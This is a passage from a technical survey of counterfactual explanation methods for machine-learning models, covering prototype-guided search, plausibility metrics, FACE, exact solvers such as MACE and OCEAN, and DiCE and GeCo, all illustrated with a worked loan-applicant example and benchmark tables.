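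The 2020 primer by Liu and colleagues gives an example of what such a search can produce. A neural network trained on the FICO data had refused a loan to an applicant, Alice. It would have approved the loan if her consolidated risk markers had been 72 instead of 65, the average age of her accounts 68 months instead of 52, and the time since her last relevant credit inquiry three months instead of two. This explanation is short and easy to check with a single query, but it is less helpful as advice, since Alice can't simply make her accounts 16 months older.

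### Searches that need fewer queries

Most later work on this search has tried to reduce its dependence on the number of features. Shao and Albayrak (2022), in *Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimisation of Nonconvex Composite Objectives*, replaced the random directions of length 1 with directions that move every feature by the same amount, up or down at random. They also replaced the ordinary gradient step, which changes each feature in proportion to its estimated slope, with one that grows exponentially with the slope and so favours the few features that matter most.

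For applicant A, an ordinary step raises income and savings in the ratio 2 to 1. If we ignore the penalties, one exponentiated step with its step-size parameter set to 2 leads to

(½·(e − 1), ½·(e^0.5 − 1)) = (0.86, 0.32)

The ratio is now about 2.6 to 1, and the loan score is just above 0.

Shao and Albayrak proved that the number of queries their method needs to reach a nearly stationary point, where small moves bring almost no improvement, grows with (ln d)/ε⁴. Here d is the number of features and ε is the permitted error. The standard method they compared it with needs a number that grows with d/ε⁴. For 4,869 features, ln d is only about 8.5, but the formulas leave out constants, so the real saving may be much smaller than the ratio of d to ln d suggests. The proof also assumes a smooth model, which again excludes trees.

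They tested the method on pertinent positives and negatives for 200 handwritten digits and 200 small colour photographs, using 200 directions per step. Its advantage was clear for the photographs, which have more pixels. For the digits' pertinent positives, the standard method did slightly better than the version with a fixed step size but worse than the one that adapts its steps automatically. The adaptive version is useful in practice because tuning the step size by hand requires extra searches, each using more queries.

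*Adaptive Stochastic Optimisation of Nonconvex Composite Objectives* (Shao, Sivrikaya and Albayrak, 2022), an extended version, also reuses earlier slope estimates to reduce noise. In theory, this lowers the dependence on ε from 1/ε⁴ to about 1/ε³ but adds a factor of (ln d)². It made no clear difference in the experiments. A competing method with momentum worked well on digits but failed to converge on the photographs, even after tuning.

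*Optimistic Optimisation of Composite Objective with Exponentiated Update* (Shao, Sivrikaya and Albayrak, 2022), by the same three researchers, examined FISTA, the solver used in CEM. With full access to the network, their version of FISTA was the fastest method for the first 100 steps of the search for pertinent positives, but it then stalled because its automatic rule had chosen a tiny step size. They left it out of the query-only tests because choosing a new step size at every step is impractical when the gradient is only a noisy estimate.

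All three papers use image classifiers to measure how quickly the objective falls. None tests the tree models and tabular data for which Dhurandhar and colleagues designed MACEM, or checks whether a lower objective gives people a better explanation.

The choice of solver can also affect the size of the change. The primer by Liu and colleagues compares four query-only attacks on Inception, each searching for a small change that makes the network mislabel a photograph. For a picture of a brambling, one solver first succeeded after 7,640 queries, with a change of length 35. Another took 53,300 queries, but its change had a length of only 8. Someone who pays for each query might settle for the first, and the explanation would then make the input seem much farther from the boundary than it is.

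*ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) saves queries by reusing the results of earlier ones. MACEM discards its 50 test points after each step, whereas ACE fits a Gaussian process to the results of all its queries so far. This surrogate estimates the probability of the wanted class at every point and the uncertainty of that estimate. ACE then queries the point with the greatest expected improvement, which favours points close to the original input and likely to lie on the boundary, and refits the surrogate with the new result. For categorical features, it fixes one set of values at a time, optimises the numerical ones, and keeps the best combination.

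ACE needs only the model's yes-or-no decision, so it works even when the model doesn't output the probabilities that MACEM needs. Guerrero and Rojas report that it used fewer queries than existing methods on data with between 21 and 784 features. However, fitting an accurate Gaussian process takes a lot of computation. ACE's surrogate, unlike LIME's, only guides the search. Its errors may waste queries or lead to a larger change than necessary, but a final query to the model can still confirm that the prediction changes.

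## Counterfactual search guided by class prototypes, 2019–2020

In July 2019, a month after MACEM appeared, Van Looveren and Klaise published a counterfactual search that does not need the gradient of the model's output. It moves the input towards a class prototype, a point that represents another class, and queries the model to see when the prediction changes. The prototype is meant to speed up the search and make the result look like a typical member of its new class.

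### A 3 that looks like a 5

A counterfactual can cross the decision boundary without resembling its new class, like the house whose extra bedrooms took it over £500,000. CEM's autoencoder penalty doesn't reliably prevent this, because the autoencoder is trained on all classes. An image that looks like an ordinary 5 has a low reconstruction error even when the classifier labels it a 3.

Van Looveren and Klaise give an example in which a search using an objective like CEM's altered a 5 slightly until the classifier labelled it a 3, but the autoencoder still reconstructed it as a clear 5. When they added a prototype, the search made a larger change and turned the 5 into an image that looked like a 6.

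### Two ways to build a prototype

The new objective is the one CEM uses for pertinent negatives, with one more term:

θ·‖ENC(x0 + δ) − proto‖²

ENC is the encoder, the half of the autoencoder that compresses an input into a shorter list of numbers, called its encoding. The prototype loss term is θ times the squared distance between the encoding of the changed input and the prototype. Features may move in either direction, so the result is an ordinary counterfactual rather than a pertinent negative.

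The first version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Query the model on a representative sample of the training data, and group the examples by predicted class.
2. Encode x0 and all the examples.
3. In each class, average the K encodings nearest to that of x0. This average is the prototype of the class.
4. Among the classes other than the original one, choose the class with the prototype nearest to the encoding of x0.
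5. Minimise the objective with FISTA, the solver used in CEM, and return the change with the smallest elastic-net penalty among those that changed the prediction.

The second version is for data without a trained encoder. For each predicted class, it builds a k-d tree, an index that repeatedly splits the data in two to speed up the search for the examples nearest to a given point. The algorithm finds the k-th nearest example to x0 in each of the other classes and uses the closest of these as the prototype. This prototype is a real example, not an average. The prototype loss is θ·‖x0 + δ − proto‖², measured on the original features.

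Both versions group the examples by the model's predictions, not by their true labels. The prototype therefore represents what the model treats as a 6, including any digits it misclassifies as 6s.

In tests on digits with K set to 2, 5, 20 and the whole class, plausibility at first improved as K grew, because the average included more examples far from the decision boundary. It got worse with the whole class, which also includes examples close to unrelated classes. *CFProto*, Seldon's documentation for the published implementation, nevertheless gives the whole class as the default.

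### Searching without the prediction loss

The prediction loss, which c multiplies, is the only term in the objective whose gradient depends on the model. With only query access to the model, estimating that gradient takes 1,568 queries per step for a 28 by 28 image. The gradient of the prototype loss depends only on the explainer's own encoder. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore remove the prediction loss by setting c to 0. The prototype loss still moves the input towards another class, and each step needs only one query, to check whether the prediction has changed.

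They timed 100 steps on one test image from each digit class. With numerical gradients, the search took 54.64 seconds without a prototype. With a prototype and no prediction loss, it took 0.53 seconds, and adding the autoencoder penalty raised this to 0.72 seconds. The number of queries fell by a larger factor than the time, from about 156,800 to 100, which would matter more to someone using a service that charges per query.

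The saving for a complete search is larger than these timings show, because the prototype also reduces the number of steps. With full access, the search without a prototype averaged 5,158 steps per digit, compared with 777 for the search guided only by the prototype. If each search took the same number of steps with query access, the search without a prototype would need about eight million queries and 47 minutes per image, while the search guided only by the prototype would need 777 queries and about four seconds. A MACEM search takes about 5,100 queries, but it uses far fewer steps and a noisier gradient.

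Removing the prediction loss also helps with decision trees and forests, because the search no longer needs a gradient from the model.

Besides query access, the method needs a sample of the training data, labelled with one query per example, and, for images, a trained encoder. The sample and encoder can be reused for every later explanation, but an outsider trying to examine a bank's model may have neither.

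### Applicant A and the saver

Suppose the sample contains two approved applicants: B, at (2, 1), and a saver at (0.5, 2), who has a slightly above-average income and large savings. The saver is 2.06 units from applicant A and B is 2.24 units away, so the k-d tree version with k = 1 uses the saver as the prototype. With β = 0 and no prediction loss, the objective is

‖δ‖² + θ·‖δ − (0.5, 2)‖²

and its minimum is at

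δ = θ/(1 + θ)·(0.5, 2)

The loan score there is 3θ/(1 + θ) − 2, which is above 0 only if θ exceeds 2. With a smaller θ, the search settles at a point where the model still refuses the loan. With a prediction loss, the search would correct this by raising c when it finds no counterfactual, but with c fixed at 0 the user has to choose a larger θ. A large enough θ will normally work for the k-d tree version, since the minimum moves towards a real case that the model has put in the new class. It is less certain to work for the encoder version, because an average of encodings may not correspond to any input in that class.

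With θ = 10, the minimum is at (0.45, 1.82), but the search returns the smallest change that flipped the prediction rather than this minimum. Every point it tries lies on the straight line from A to the saver, which crosses the decision boundary at (0.33, 1.33), so if the steps are small, the answer will be just past that crossing. The crossing is 1.37 units from A, whereas the nearest counterfactual is 0.89 away. A larger θ would give almost the same answer, which may be why Van Looveren and Klaise found that values from 10 to 200 all worked well on their tabular data.

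To follow the explanation, A would have to raise savings four times as much as income, even though the model gives income twice the weight of savings. The four-to-one ratio comes entirely from the saver, because without the prediction loss the model affects only the labels in the sample and the check after each step. The counterfactual is valid, but A would be wrong to conclude from it that savings count for more than income.

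Keeping the prediction loss gives the model's weights some influence. With θ = 1 and the loan score in place of probabilities, any c above 0.4 puts the minimum at (0.45, 1.10), which is 1.19 units from A. Income now makes up a larger part of the change.

The choice of prototype matters even more. If the saver were missing from the sample, the prototype would be B, and the line from A to B crosses the boundary at (0.8, 0.4), which is the nearest counterfactual. B is farther from A than the saver is but would have led to a smaller change, so choosing the nearest prototype doesn't ensure a small change. A's explanation can also depend on whether one other person is in the data.

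Seldon lets users choose the target class. The nearest prototype to a 9 might be a 4, but a user can ask for a 7. Users can also set a minimum trust score, which is the counterfactual's distance from the prototype of the original class divided by its distance from the prototype of the new one. If the prototype for refused applicants is at (0, 0), the counterfactual at (0.33, 1.33) has a trust score of 2, and the nearest counterfactual, at (0.8, 0.4), scores 0.55. A threshold of 1 would reject it as too similar to a refused applicant.

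### Measuring plausibility with autoencoders

To compare versions of the objective, Van Looveren and Klaise devised two plausibility scores, IM1 and IM2. Both use autoencoders trained on a single class. Let x′ be the counterfactual, AEnew an autoencoder trained only on its new class, AEold one trained only on the original class, and AE one trained on all classes. The scores are

IM1 = ‖x′ − AEnew(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AEold(x′)‖² + ε)

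IM2 = ‖AEnew(x′) − AE(x′)‖² / (Σ|x′k| + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both. An IM1 below 1 means that the autoencoder for the new class reconstructs the counterfactual better than the one for the original class. A low IM2 means that the new-class autoencoder and the general one produce similar reconstructions. The 3 that looked like a 5 had an IM1 of 1.81 and an IM2 of 0.15, while the 6 had 1.04 and 0.12.

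The main experiment explained 50 test digits from each of the ten classes, with three random seeds for each digit, so every version produced 1,500 counterfactuals. All versions had full access to the model and included the elastic-net penalty. The table gives the averages.

| Loss | Other terms | Seconds | Gradient steps | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prediction | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 0.165 |
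| B | Prediction, autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 0.160 |
| C | Prediction, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 | 0.109 |
| D | Prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 | 0.126 |
| E | Prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 | 0.110 |
| F | Autoencoder, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 | 0.127 |

Adding the prototype to loss A reduced the search time by 77%. Without the prototype, most of that time went to finding a workable value of c. The autoencoder penalty also shortened the search on average, but its effect varied greatly between images.

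The prototype improved both plausibility scores more than the autoencoder did, and dropping the prediction loss did not make them worse. However, both scores compare the counterfactual with the data, not with the model, and the experiment did not test whether the classifier relied on the changed pixels.

Adding the autoencoder penalty to the prototype term appears to have made the images less plausible, as losses D and F scored worse than C and E. However, Van Looveren and Klaise also halved θ from 200 to 100 whenever they used both terms, so the lower weight on the prototype term may be responsible.

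All six IM1 averages are above 1, so even with a prototype, the original digit's autoencoder typically reconstructed the counterfactual better than the new digit's did. The prototypes brought the images closer to their new class, but by this measure the images were not yet typical of it.

A third check used a statistical test to compare counterfactuals with real digits of the same predicted class. In classes with more than 200 examples, the test mostly distinguished the counterfactuals from real digits for losses A and B, the two without a prototype. When Van Looveren and Klaise pooled all the classes, loss A seemed to do well because its counterfactuals hardly differed from the original images. As a group, they looked like ordinary digits with the wrong labels. A plausibility test that ignores class would therefore miss the problem that prototypes are meant to solve.

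The gain in plausibility came with larger changes. Loss A, which penalises only the size of the change, gave the sparsest results. Adding a prototype made the changes larger, but by less than adding the autoencoder penalty did, at least when K was small.

### Nineteen breast-cancer cases

The second experiment used breast-cancer data with 30 features and took the prototypes from k-d trees. The model, a small neural network, classified cells as malignant or benign.

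| Loss | Other terms | Seconds | Gradient steps | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prediction | 2.68 | 2,752 | 2.07 | 0.765 |
| B | Prediction, prototype | 0.35 | 253 | 0.94 | 0.147 |
| C | Prototype | 0.22 | 182 | 0.88 | 0.141 |

The improvements are larger than for the digits, and IM1 falls below 1. But the test set contained only the last 19 of the 569 cases. Van Looveren and Klaise ran each search with five random seeds, giving 95 results per version. Repeating the search on the same cases doesn't show how well the method would work on other cases.

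Loss A again gave the sparsest changes. The 30 features are three values (the mean, the error and the worst) for each of ten attributes, such as the radius of the cell nuclei. The versions with a prototype changed more features, but more of them belonged to the same attribute. This makes sense because if the worst radius in a sample rises, the mean radius usually rises too. A longer list of changes can therefore describe a simpler difference between two samples. Some features may also appear in the explanation only because they are correlated with others, even if the model ignores them.

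Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) could not reproduce these scores in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*. Using Seldon's implementation and 100 test cases, they got an average IM1 of 2.81 for the version with a prediction loss and a prototype, compared with the original 0.94. They checked the settings and repeated the test with 19 cases, but still could not match the original result. They explained a different classifier, a group of 20 networks, which may account for some of the gap. On digits, their IM1 of 1.12 was slightly better than the original 1.21.

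They also tested an adversarial attack that changes one feature at a time and is not designed to produce plausible results. On digits, its IM1 was 1.11, practically the same as the prototype search's, and its absolute changes summed to 14.4 on average, compared with 47.7 for the prototype search. On the breast-cancer data, its IM1 was 1.06, much better than the prototype search's 2.81. Either the prototypes did little to improve plausibility in these tests, or IM1 did not measure the improvement.

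### A black image with a good score

Evidence suggests that the scores themselves are at fault. Schut and colleagues calculated IM1 and IM2 for real digits from the target class, which are as plausible as a counterfactual can be, and for random images from EMNIST, a different dataset of handwritten characters. IM1 distinguished the two groups, but IM2 showed no significant difference, so they stopped using it.

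In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) found that an almost completely black image had a better IM2 score than a legible 8. A black image contains so little that two autoencoders reconstruct it almost identically. They also found faults in IM1. When they turned a 1 into a 7 and into a 0, the two results looked about equally realistic, but the 7's IM1 score was twice as good. They suggest that the 0 did worse because it has more white pixels, which add to the reconstruction error.

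The scores also depend on how the pixels are scaled. Hvilshøj and colleagues took the same counterfactuals, changed the pixel range from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1], and retrained the autoencoders. The average IM2 of the prototype search rose from 0.0053 to 0.0194. Much of this rise comes from the denominator of IM2, which is the sum of the absolute pixel values. In the first range, black and white pixels both have an absolute value of 0.5, so the sum is close to 392 for almost any digit. In the second, black pixels count as 0 and the sum is typically about 100. Dividing by this sum was supposed to make scores comparable across classes, but it has almost no effect in the first range, which Van Looveren and Klaise used.

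The two papers report very different values, even though they use the same pixel range and autoencoder design. The IM2 of 0.0053 is about a twentieth of the original paper's values for the versions with a prototype. A single IM1 or IM2 value is therefore of little use outside the experiment that produced it.

As an alternative, Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed the oracle score, the share of valid counterfactuals that a second, separately trained classifier puts in the same class as the first does. The idea is that an adversarial change usually depends on quirks of one model, whereas a second classifier should also recognise a convincing image of a 6. They compared three methods on digits and on photographs of faces, where the task was to add or remove make-up.

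| Method | IM1, digits | Oracle score, digits | IM1, faces | Oracle score, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 0.99 | 73% | 0.98 | 83% |
| Prototype search | 0.99 | 38% | 0.99 | 33% |
| Generative model | 0.88 | 93% | 1.03 | 90% |

On faces, IM1 hardly differed between the methods and was slightly worse for the generative model, whose images looked the most realistic. The generative model had the best oracle score on both datasets.

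The prototype search was designed to make counterfactuals plausible, but it got the lowest oracle scores, and Hvilshøj and colleagues thought its images generally looked no better than those from Wachter and colleagues' search. Part of the reason may be the original selection rule, which keeps the smallest change that flips the prediction and so may undo much of the prototype's effect. The result then lies just past the boundary, as it did for applicant A, where a second classifier with a slightly different boundary can easily disagree.

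The oracle score has its own problems. When Hvilshøj and colleagues changed the pixel range and retrained the second classifier, the score for Wachter and colleagues' search on digits fell from 73% to 48%, while the prototype search's score stayed at about 38%. The generative model also explained a different classifier than the other two methods did. The comparison is therefore more useful for assessing the scores than for ranking the methods.

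### Distances between categories

MACEM's frequency map ordered categories by how common they were. Van Looveren and Klaise show the effect on education levels in the Adult census data, where the order from most to least common is high-school graduate, bachelor's degree, dropout, associate degree, master's degree, professional school and doctorate. A search from high-school graduate to associate degree therefore has to pass through bachelor's degree and then dropout.

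They instead place categories on a line according to how different they are, using one of two distances. The Modified Value Distance Metric (MVDM) compares the model's predictions for cases in each category. The distance between categories v1 and v2 is

d(v1, v2) = Σ |P(class i given v1) − P(class i given v2)|

summed over all classes. Here P is the share of cases in the category that the model puts in class i. If a model approves 80% of employed applicants and 30% of unemployed ones, the distance between the two categories is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

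The Association-Based Distance Metric (ABDM) compares the other features instead of the predictions. For each feature, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the distribution of values among cases with v1 is from the distribution among cases with v2, and the distance is the sum of these divergences. Two education levels, for example, are close if people who have them tend to be similar in age, occupation, working hours and so on. Numerical features have to be sorted into ranges before they can be compared this way.

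For education, ABDM orders the categories as most people would expect, from dropout through high school and degrees to doctorate. It fails when a feature is unrelated to all the others, because the distances are then zero or noise. Van Looveren and Klaise recommend MVDM in such cases, and Seldon also offers a weighted mixture of the two methods.

Multidimensional scaling then places the categories on a plane so that the distances between them match the calculated ones as closely as possible. The method takes one of the outermost categories as the origin and represents every other category by its distance from it. During the search, the feature's value moves along this one-dimensional scale, and the algorithm rounds it to the nearest category before querying the model.

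Reducing a plane to a line loses information. Three occupations that are equally different from one another form an equilateral triangle. On the line, one becomes the origin and the other two get the same number, so the search can't distinguish them. The frequency map had the same problem with equally common categories. An order that works for education, which has natural levels, may not work for occupation or country of birth.

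In their example from the census data, the model predicts that a 46-year-old married man with a blue-collar job in the private sector earns no more than $50,000 a year. The counterfactual changes his education from high school to a bachelor's degree and his employer to a state government, and the prediction rises above $50,000. Everything else, including his blue-collar occupation, stays the same. Van Looveren and Klaise support their distances with examples like this one, but did not measure whether they produce better counterfactuals than the frequency map.

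They also suggest that holding constant the features people can't change would turn counterfactuals into concrete steps towards a different prediction. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) object to this kind of claim in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude from their review that the main algorithms rest on correlations and not on a theory of causes, which can make their explanations wrong or biased. Moving to a state employer may change the model's prediction for this man without raising his pay.

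### FACE: a path through real people

A prototype makes the end point of a change more plausible but not the route to it. In *FACE* (2019, presented at a conference in 2020), Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues argue that a counterfactual is of little practical use unless people could reach it through small, realistic changes. Their method links each training example to others nearby and gives each link a weighted length, which is its length multiplied by a factor that is higher where data are sparse. Users can forbid certain links, such as those that change a person's sex. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the smallest total weighted length from the original input to an example that the model puts in the desired class with enough confidence. In one test, the route from a handwritten 0 to an 8 passed through a series of other real zeros of gradually changing shape.

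FACE returns a real case, so its counterfactual is at least as plausible as the data. The counterfactual is also valid, since the model has already classified that case, and the method needs no gradient. Its disadvantage is that the case it returns may be far from the original. If B and the saver were the only approved applicants in the data, FACE could only return one of them for applicant A. Poyiadzi and colleagues required a probability of at least 0.75 in their tests on artificial data. The saver's approval probability is 0.73, so with this threshold FACE would return B, which is 2.24 units from A in a straight line. Growing Spheres would have found a flip at less than half that distance.

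The network of links can also need a lot of memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used an implementation whose memory use grows with the square of the number of examples, so it had to run on only a fraction of the data. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) avoids building the whole network. It starts with a known counterfactual and adds one point at a time, favouring points that lie towards the counterfactual and can be reached through dense regions. FACE can miss an empty region along a link, because it estimates the link's density only at the midpoint or from the link's length. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) instead estimates how probable the data are at every point along a path, which penalises links that cross empty regions.

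## Exact solvers, genetic search and the limits of computation, 2019–2026

FACE and the prototype search allow a larger change in exchange for plausibility. A gradient search for the nearest counterfactual can also return a larger change than necessary if it stops at a local minimum, and its output doesn't show whether a much smaller change would have worked. We can check the answer for applicant A against the formula, but for a forest of 100 trees we need a solver that can prove no closer counterfactual exists.

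From 2019, several researchers borrowed exact solvers from operations research and software verification. These methods need a complete description of the model, not just query access, because any finite number of queries could miss a closer counterfactual.

### Integer programming for linear models

*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) dealt with features in credit data that mix numbers with special codes. One FICO feature records the months since an applicant last fell behind on a payment, but it also uses codes such as −9 for someone with no credit bureau record. Analysts usually split such a feature into a numeric column and a yes-or-no column for each code. A search that treats these columns as independent can switch on two codes at once, a combination no applicant could have.

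Russell rules this out with linear constraints. Let dj be the column for special code j, and let dc be an extra column that is 1 when the feature holds an ordinary number c, between L and U. F is a default value for c. The constraints are

Σ dj + dc = 1

F − (F − L)·dc ≤ c ≤ F + (U − F)·dc

and every d must be 0 or 1. Exactly one column is therefore on. If it is dc, the number can take any value in its range. Otherwise, the number has to equal F.

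The solver minimises a weighted sum of absolute changes, subject to these constraints and the requirement that the linear classifier give the desired decision. The decision is a constraint, so there is no λ to tune. In Wachter and colleagues' objective, a large λ creates a deep, narrow valley around the decision boundary that makes optimisers unstable.

A mixed-integer programme is a problem that mixes ordinary numbers with 0-or-1 variables, and solvers usually handle it by branch and bound. The solver first lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy. The minimum of this relaxed problem can't be larger than the true minimum, so it is a lower bound. The solver then splits the problem in two, fixing one variable at 0 in one half and at 1 in the other, and repeats the process on each half. It discards any part whose lower bound is no better than the best solution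 found so far. When no parts remain, the best solution found is the true minimum.

For applicant A, with both features weighted equally, the programme returns a rise in income of 1. To get a second explanation, Russell forbids the change just reported and solves again, which gives a rise in savings of 2. Forbidding that change too leaves no solution, so the procedure drops the new constraint, finds the same rise in savings again and stops.

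These extra explanations can reveal information that a single counterfactual omits. Russell trained a logistic regression on the law-school data that Wachter and colleagues had used. For one student who was not black and had an above-average predicted grade, their search had reported only a lower LSAT score. Russell's procedure listed three ways to get a below-average prediction: a lower LSAT score, a lower GPA, or being black. The two classifiers differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the third explanation exposes the bias without anyone having to examine a black student's case.

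The FICO data have 23 features, which become 56 columns after the split. Russell estimated that running a separate search for every combination of special codes, as Wachter and colleagues had done for race, would take about four million runs. One explanation showed that an applicant's only obstacle was a missing external risk estimate, which is easy to fix. Explanations further down the lists were less useful, and one changed 13 features. Russell did not report solve times, and the method covers only linear models.

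### Translating a model into logic

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) extended the guarantee to decision trees, forests and small neural networks. Its method, MACE, translates the model into a logical formula. Each leaf of a tree becomes a statement such as "income is above 1 and the output is approval". Each ReLU unit in a neural network, which outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, becomes a choice between those two cases.

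MACE adds the condition that the changed input lies within a distance t of the original. A satisfiability solver then either finds an input that meets all the conditions or proves that none exists. MACE repeatedly halves the range of possible distances to find the smallest workable t.

Suppose applicant A's nearest approval lies at a Manhattan distance between 0 and 4. The solver finds an approval within 2 but proves there is none within 1, because the highest score there is 0 and approval requires more. It then finds one within 1.5 and another within 1.25. After these four calls, the true distance is known to be between 1 and 1.25. MACE scales distances to run from 0 to 1, so a tolerance of 0.001 takes ten calls and a tolerance of 0.00001 takes 17.

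The method works only for someone who can translate the whole model, despite the "model-agnostic" in the paper's title. It also supports rules such as "age may not fall". Karimi and colleagues used such a rule to study a random forest trained on the Adult census data. Under the Manhattan distance, 20% of the nearest counterfactuals changed the person's age. Forbidding age changes roughly doubled the average distance for those people, which suggests that the forest relied heavily on age. With an ordinary heuristic, the increase might only have meant that the second search missed closer counterfactuals.

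They explained 500 unfavourable predictions for each model on three datasets. The table shows the range of average times per explanation across datasets and distances, at a tolerance of 0.001.

| Model | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.3 to 11 |
| Decision tree | 4 to 18 |
| Random forest | 9 to 69 |
| Neural network, two layers of 10 units | 79 to 34,101 |

The longest average is about nine and a half hours, although Karimi and colleagues give three hours as the upper limit in their text. A network with 20 ReLU units can have about a million combinations of active and inactive units, and each additional unit doubles that number.

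The tolerance can also have a large effect on the results. For the forest trained on the Credit data, MACE's counterfactuals were on average 61% closer than the nearest training example with the other prediction. When Karimi and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.00001, this rose to 97%. Many of the earlier counterfactuals must therefore have been several times farther away than necessary. The minimum distances in these data are so small that an error of 0.001 is large by comparison.

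### Integer programmes for forests

A forest needs a more compact formulation, and Parmentier and Vidal (2021) developed one, called OCEAN, in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*. For each tree, OCEAN uses one 0-or-1 variable per level to record whether the counterfactual goes left or right. A hundred trees with five levels need 500 such variables, whereas one variable per leaf would mean up to 3,200. Further constraints rule out combinations of paths that nobody could satisfy, such as a path in one tree that requires an income above 1 and a path in another that requires an income of at most 0.5.

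The main comparison used forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of five, and 20 cases per dataset. It included MACE and feature tweaking, a heuristic that looks for alternative paths through individual trees and checks whether they change the forest's decision. The distance column shows how many times farther away feature tweaking's counterfactuals were than the nearest ones.

| Dataset | Features | Feature tweaking, seconds | Feature tweaking, distance | MACE, seconds | OCEAN, seconds |
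|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11 | 3.0 | 15.9 | 20.6 | 1.2 |
| Credit default | 14 | 29.4 | 10.2 | 41.3 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS | 5 | 22.7 | 4.5 | 15.8 | 0.5 |
| German Credit | 9 | 16.3 | 4.8 | 19.0 | 1.2 |
| Online news | 47 | 10.1 | 31.7 | over 900 | 3.0 |
| Phishing | 30 | 11.0 | 1.4 | over 900 | 0.5 |
| Spam | 57 | none found | none found | over 900 | 2.7 |
| Student grades | 30 | none found | none found | over 900 | 1.1 |

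The heuristic was also no faster than the exact method, so it had no advantage on these forests. MACE's counterfactuals were up to 1.2 times as far from the original input as OCEAN's because of MACE's tolerance. Even with 500 trees, OCEAN finished the hardest case within two minutes.

The nearest counterfactual is often unusual, because a forest assigns classes almost arbitrarily where training data is sparse, and an exact solver will choose a point there if it is the closest. Parmentier and Vidal therefore added an isolation forest, a set of trees whose random splits tend to isolate unusual inputs after only a few steps. They required the counterfactual to reach a minimum average depth in these trees, set to exclude the most unusual 10% of training examples in the target class.

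Without this requirement, none of the 20 counterfactuals for the credit-default data was plausible by this test. Adding it raised their average distance from the original inputs from 0.03 to 0.56. For German Credit, the share of plausible counterfactuals rose from 25% to 100%, and the average distance from 0.09 to 1.13. For online news and spam, every counterfactual already passed, so the distance hardly changed. Solve times roughly doubled overall. Parmentier and Vidal argue that this is not a trade-off, because a nearby but misleading target may not help anyone.

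*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search further with constraint programming. Changing an income between two neighbouring thresholds doesn't change a forest's prediction, so the solver only needs to choose an interval. On ten datasets, again with 100 trees of depth five, the method took a median of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds per explanation for forests that average class probabilities, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. These times include building the optimisation problem, so they can't be compared directly with the 2021 figures. For forests in which each tree casts one vote for a class, a third type of solver, based on Boolean logic, was usually fastest.

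Plausibility also varied with the set-up. Without an isolation forest, 70% of the credit-default counterfactuals passed their plausibility test, compared with none in the 2021 experiment.

If many people need explanations from the same forest, most of the computation can be done once. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) convert the forest into boxes within which the prediction is constant. The nearest counterfactual is the closest point of the nearest box with the wanted class. In tests on data with 7 to 23 features, a spatial index found it in a few milliseconds to a fraction of a second. In the worst case, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the depth of the forest, so this conversion may be impractical for larger models.

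### DiCE: several counterfactuals at once

Exact solvers remain slow for neural networks and unusable with query access. Other methods give up the guarantee and aim for useful answers. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020, searches for a set of k counterfactuals together. Its gradient version minimises

(1/k)·Σ loss(f(ci), y′) + (λ1/k)·Σ d(ci, x0) − λ2·det(K)

where c1 to ck are the counterfactuals and y′ is the wanted output. The first two terms favour validity and proximity. The last rewards diversity, using the determinant of a table K with entries

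Kij = 1/(1 + d(ci, cj))

If two counterfactuals are identical, the determinant is 0. Applicant A's two options, raising income by 1 or savings by 2, are a Manhattan distance of 3 apart, which gives a determinant of 1 − (1/4)² = 0.94. Two near-copies of the income-only change would be closer to A on average but would have a diversity score near 0, so λ1 and λ2 determine which set is chosen. Russell's procedure has no such weights, but it chooses its explanations one at a time and can't revise the earlier ones.

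The gradient version of DiCE needs a differentiable model. The software also includes a genetic version, which needs only query access and so works for trees. Researchers use the name "DiCE" for both, and sometimes for a third method that trains a generator, so a benchmark result for DiCE is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

### GeCo: starting from the smallest number of changes

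Schleich and Zhang (2021) designed *GeCo*, a genetic algorithm, to find counterfactual explanations while a user waits. Users can write rules such as "age may only rise" or "if education rises, age must rise by at least four years". They can also group related features, such as education and income, so that the search uses only combinations that occur in the data.

GeCo begins with the original input and makes up to 20 variants for each group of features, changing only that group. It keeps the 100 fittest candidates. In each later round, it changes one more group in each candidate, combines pairs of good candidates that changed different groups, and again keeps the fittest 100. It stops when the top five are all valid and no new candidate has displaced any of them. GeCo therefore tries candidates with few changes first and moves on to more complicated ones only if they improve the result.

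The fitness score, where lower is better, is

d(δ) if the prediction has flipped

d(δ) + 1 + (1 − f(x0 + δ)) otherwise

Here f is the probability of the wanted class and d runs from 0 to 1, so every valid candidate scores better than every invalid one. Suppose both of A's features range from −4 to 4, and d averages the changes after dividing each by 8, the width of that range. An income of 0.9 gives an approval probability of only 0.45 and scores 1.61. An income of 1.1 is enough for approval and scores 0.07. GeCo draws its values from the data, so if no recorded income lies between 0.9 and 1.1, it can't report a smaller rise than the one to 1.1.

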